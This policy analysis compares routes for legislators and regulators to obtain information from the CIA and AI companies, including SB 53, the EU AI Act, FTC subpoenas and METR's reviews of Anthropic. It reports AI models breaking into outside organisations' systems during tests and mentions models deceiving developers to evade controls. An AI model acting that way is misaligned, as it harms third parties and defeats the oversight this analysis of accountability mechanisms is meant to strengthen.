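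The duty to report covert actions to Congress began as a condition on funding. In December 1974, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment barred the CIA from spending on covert operations abroad unless the president found each one important to national security and reported it to Congress "in a timely fashion." Congress later made reporting a general duty, but Section 504 still forbids spending government money on a covert action until the president has approved it in a formal finding. The president can delay telling Congress about the finding. Ronald Reagan did this under the earlier rules in January 1986, when he approved the arms sales behind the Iran-Contra affair and told the CIA not to inform Congress. Legislators learned of the sales from the press that November.

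Officials can also choose to inform very few people. The CIA began detaining and harshly interrogating terrorism suspects in 2002, but most members of the intelligence committees first heard about the program in September 2006, hours before President George W. Bush announced it on television.

A subpoena turns a request into a legal order, but a committee cannot enforce it alone. If an official refuses to comply, the House or Senate can hold that person in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department. The department does not prosecute officials who withhold documents on the president's instructions. The House or Senate can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. In June 2012 the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt over documents about a failed operation against gun smugglers. The House sued and received many of the documents in 2016, after a judge ruled against the administration.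 The lawsuit ended in 2019.

Private citizens have less protection from congressional subpoenas than government officials do. In 2024 Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former advisers to Donald Trump, each served four months in prison for defying a House committee's subpoena. AI executives can't claim executive privilege for their own companies' test results, so a subpoena might work better on an AI company than on the CIA.

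The Senate can also delay a nominee, as Tom Cotton threatened to do in the 2023 documents dispute. This tactic worked more clearly in 2013, when President Barack Obama nominated John Brennan to lead the CIA. Members of the Senate intelligence committee had long wanted the legal opinions behind drone strikes on American citizens. The White House began sharing them the day before Brennan's hearing, and the committee approved him on March 5, after gaining access to the rest. The tactic required no new law and did not affect the CIA's budget, but the committee lost this leverage once the Senate confirmed Brennan.

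Congress gets another chance to bargain when a legal power is due to expire. In April 2024 it renewed Section 702, the surveillance law that had been due to lapse during the 2023 dispute, for only two years. The renewal also gave certain congressional leaders the right to attend hearings of the secret court that supervises the surveillance. Officials have reason to take expiration dates seriously, because a related power to collect business records lapsed in March 2020 when the House and Senate could not agree to extend it.

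An expiring power is like a fence on funds because the agency loses something if Congress does nothing. With a subpoena, by contrast, delay usually helps the agency. But such powers come up for renewal only every few years, and many intelligence activities need no renewal apart from their funding.

Committees sometimes accept access on an agency's terms. The Senate intelligence committee began studying the CIA's interrogation program in 2009. Its staff read more than six million pages in a building the agency had leased, on computers the agency provided. Senator Dianne Feinstein later told the Senate that the CIA had removed roughly 900 documents or pages in 2010 without telling the committee. The staff still produced a report of more than 6,700 pages that contradicted much of what officials had said about the program, but the public did not see a summary until December 2014.

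### State officials' rights at OpenAI

The agreements that let OpenAI restructure in 2025 also gave state attorneys general continuing rights to information. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, senior company managers must be available to meet with the state's lawyers every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission." This part of the agreement does not mention test results or incident reports, so the state's lawyers have to know what to ask for.

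The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that takes away the nonprofit's power to appoint directors or materially reduces its special share rights
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change, and the nonprofit, rather than the company, reimburses the cost. The reimbursement covers lawyers and bankers who study a transaction, but not engineers who examine a model.

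Under the notice rule, a notice that leaves out required information does not count as filed, so the 21 days don't begin. A missing document therefore delays a transaction that OpenAI wants, without anyone having to go to court first. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and it would have to give notice if the plan reduced the nonprofit's rights. The rule gives the state leverage only when OpenAI wants a transaction that requires notice.

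California's attorney general has a right to see the unpublished contract that gives OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee its approval right. OpenAI's nonprofit must also notify him before the committee's authority changes materially. The Delaware Department of Justice also secured advance notice of significant governance changes. The California agreement sets no fines and sends disputes to a San Francisco court. But the state's charity law already gave the attorney general the power to demand documents and sworn testimony from charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit.

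### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments.

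The law also covers some information about unreleased models. Companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state keeps these reports confidential. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

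It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face. The law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about each of these conditions. The reporting deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI took a week to realize its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had gone public.

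SB 53 requires companies to follow the frameworks they publish, but the companies write these frameworks themselves. The law requires a framework to address internal use but doesn't specify how strict it must be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the framework Anthropic wrote for compliance places no binding limits on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility. He also said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

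New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one occurred. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it does not yet give anyone a right to information.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials much more power. Companies whose models pose what the act calls systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay," and the code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The European Commission can demand documents and examine a model directly, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market. A company that refuses a request or gives misleading answers can face the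 same 3 percent fine as one that breaks the act's other rules on these models. But the act largely concerns models on the European market, so the Commission may struggle to use it to examine a research model that a company never plans to sell.

### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand records that no disclosure law specifically covers. Its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public on September 30, 2026, amid scrutiny of safety incidents the companies had not previously disclosed, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). Two weeks later, the agency subpoenaed both companies. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported the subpoenas, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed them in CBS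 News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) summarizes what an unnamed source told Axios about the subpoenas. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make executives testify, and Axios reported later in October that the agency had demanded testimony from some Anthropic executives.

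These subpoenas could uncover internal messages that contradict a company's public claims, which a quarterly summary probably would not. But the FTC investigates unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and a dangerous research model that no consumer has used fits poorly into such a case. A company can also ask the agency to narrow or cancel a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the company risks contempt only if it defies that order.

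The agency generally keeps what it collects confidential but can share it with a congressional committee that asks. Congress could therefore learn about an AI company's incidents without withholding money or issuing its own subpoena.

### What Anthropic let METR see

AI companies have voluntarily granted much of the deepest outside access to their records. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies.

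In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based entirely on the internal version of the company's August report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight."

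Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." The examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

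Anthropic chose to allow the review and could have vetoed its publication or removed any part of it. It did neither, although METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators would work at the company, which could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still redact confidential information. It also cited a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

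With this deeper access, METR examined the risk from AI systems automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic estimated the factor at just below two and said it could plausibly be higher. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

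Preparing records for outsiders can also reveal things the company did not know. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, staff found a set the search had missed, which led them to discover a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In an earlier review, METR (2026) noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no."

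Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those supervisors.

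METR's published criticism suggests that it is not simply deferring to Anthropic, but it does not show that METR has authority over the company. Anthropic could end the arrangement after a review it disliked. That would be embarrassing, especially after such a public commitment, but Anthropic might accept the embarrassment to protect a secret it badly wanted to keep.

### A committee that Anthropic refused

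Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on November 27 for an unredacted copy of METR's report on how much AI was accelerating the company's research. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 (White, 2026). She wrote that the redacted information could help other AI developers, but acknowledged that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

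Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the company could show the information to his committee in confidence and still keep it from its competitors. He asked for a copy by December 11.

The committee controls none of Anthropic's money. Commons committees can formally summon witnesses and demand documents, but the House has not fined anyone since 1666 and would struggle to enforce an order against an American company. Anthropic would face no automatic penalty for missing the deadline, whereas an agency with fenced funds cannot spend them until it meets the legislature's conditions.

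### Comparison with a fence

| Route | Speed | Information covered | Who receives it | If the organization refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | Deadline in the law, once Congress passes it | Whatever the clause names | Congressional committees | The money stays unavailable |
| California's OpenAI agreement | Quarterly meetings; 21 days' notice of four changes | Operations, mission and major transactions | Attorney general | An incomplete notice delays the change; other disputes go to court |
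| SB 53 | 15 days for most incidents | Incidents and summaries of risk | State officials; the public for frameworks and model reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours for incidents | Incidents and safety policies | State officials; the public for safety policies | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | 2 to 15 days for serious incidents | Documents and the model itself | European Commission | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue |
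| FTC subpoena | Weeks or months, longer if a company fights it | Internal records and testimony relevant to consumer protection | FTC, and Congress on request | Court order, then possible contempt |
| METR's access | Potentially immediate | Close to what employees see | METR; the public gets a redacted account | No legal penalty |

### Do overseers still need control of money?

Disclosure laws avoid some of the main weaknesses of a fence. A company can't escape a fine by finding another investor, and every large developer has to follow the same rules, so an open company doesn't lose business to a secretive one. Officials also don't need to know that an incident happened before they can ask about it. They can enforce the law without stopping work they value, while a congressional committee that withholds money may have to harm a program it supports.

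The law can also punish lying. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whereas a typical funding fence releases the money once a report arrives, even if the report is misleading.

The opposing view is that a duty to provide access mostly leads to legal disputes unless a quick penalty backs it. The CIA's interrogation program stayed hidden from most of its legal overseers for four years, and the House waited almost four years for many of the documents it sought from Holder. AI companies would have similar reasons to delay, and the models in dispute could be obsolete by the time a court ruled.

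When fines are small, a company can easily afford to delay compliance. In the hypothetical training run described earlier, idle chips cost $4.8 million a day, so California's maximum fine for one violation equals about five hours of lost computing. A company that expected a report to lead to expensive new safeguards might prefer to pay the fine.

European fines are large enough to matter. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fine of 3 percent would be $1.5 billion. A 10 percent chance of paying it is an expected loss of $150 million, close to the $180 million that the company in the earlier example would expect to lose by ignoring the board's fence. But the fence would take effect within days, while a fine would probably take years and could be reduced on appeal.

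On present evidence, legal duties seem good at getting companies to publish policies and report incidents that clearly fit a definition. They are less reliable for obtaining the detailed, disputed evidence that METR saw, which outsiders still get mostly with companies' permission. Control of funding is one way to penalize refusal, but a legislature could also do this by letting a legal permission lapse or by refusing to process an incomplete filing. For example, a law could bar employees from using a new model internally until the company had given evaluators its full test records. The company would lose useful work every day it waited, and the evaluators would not need to control its funding.
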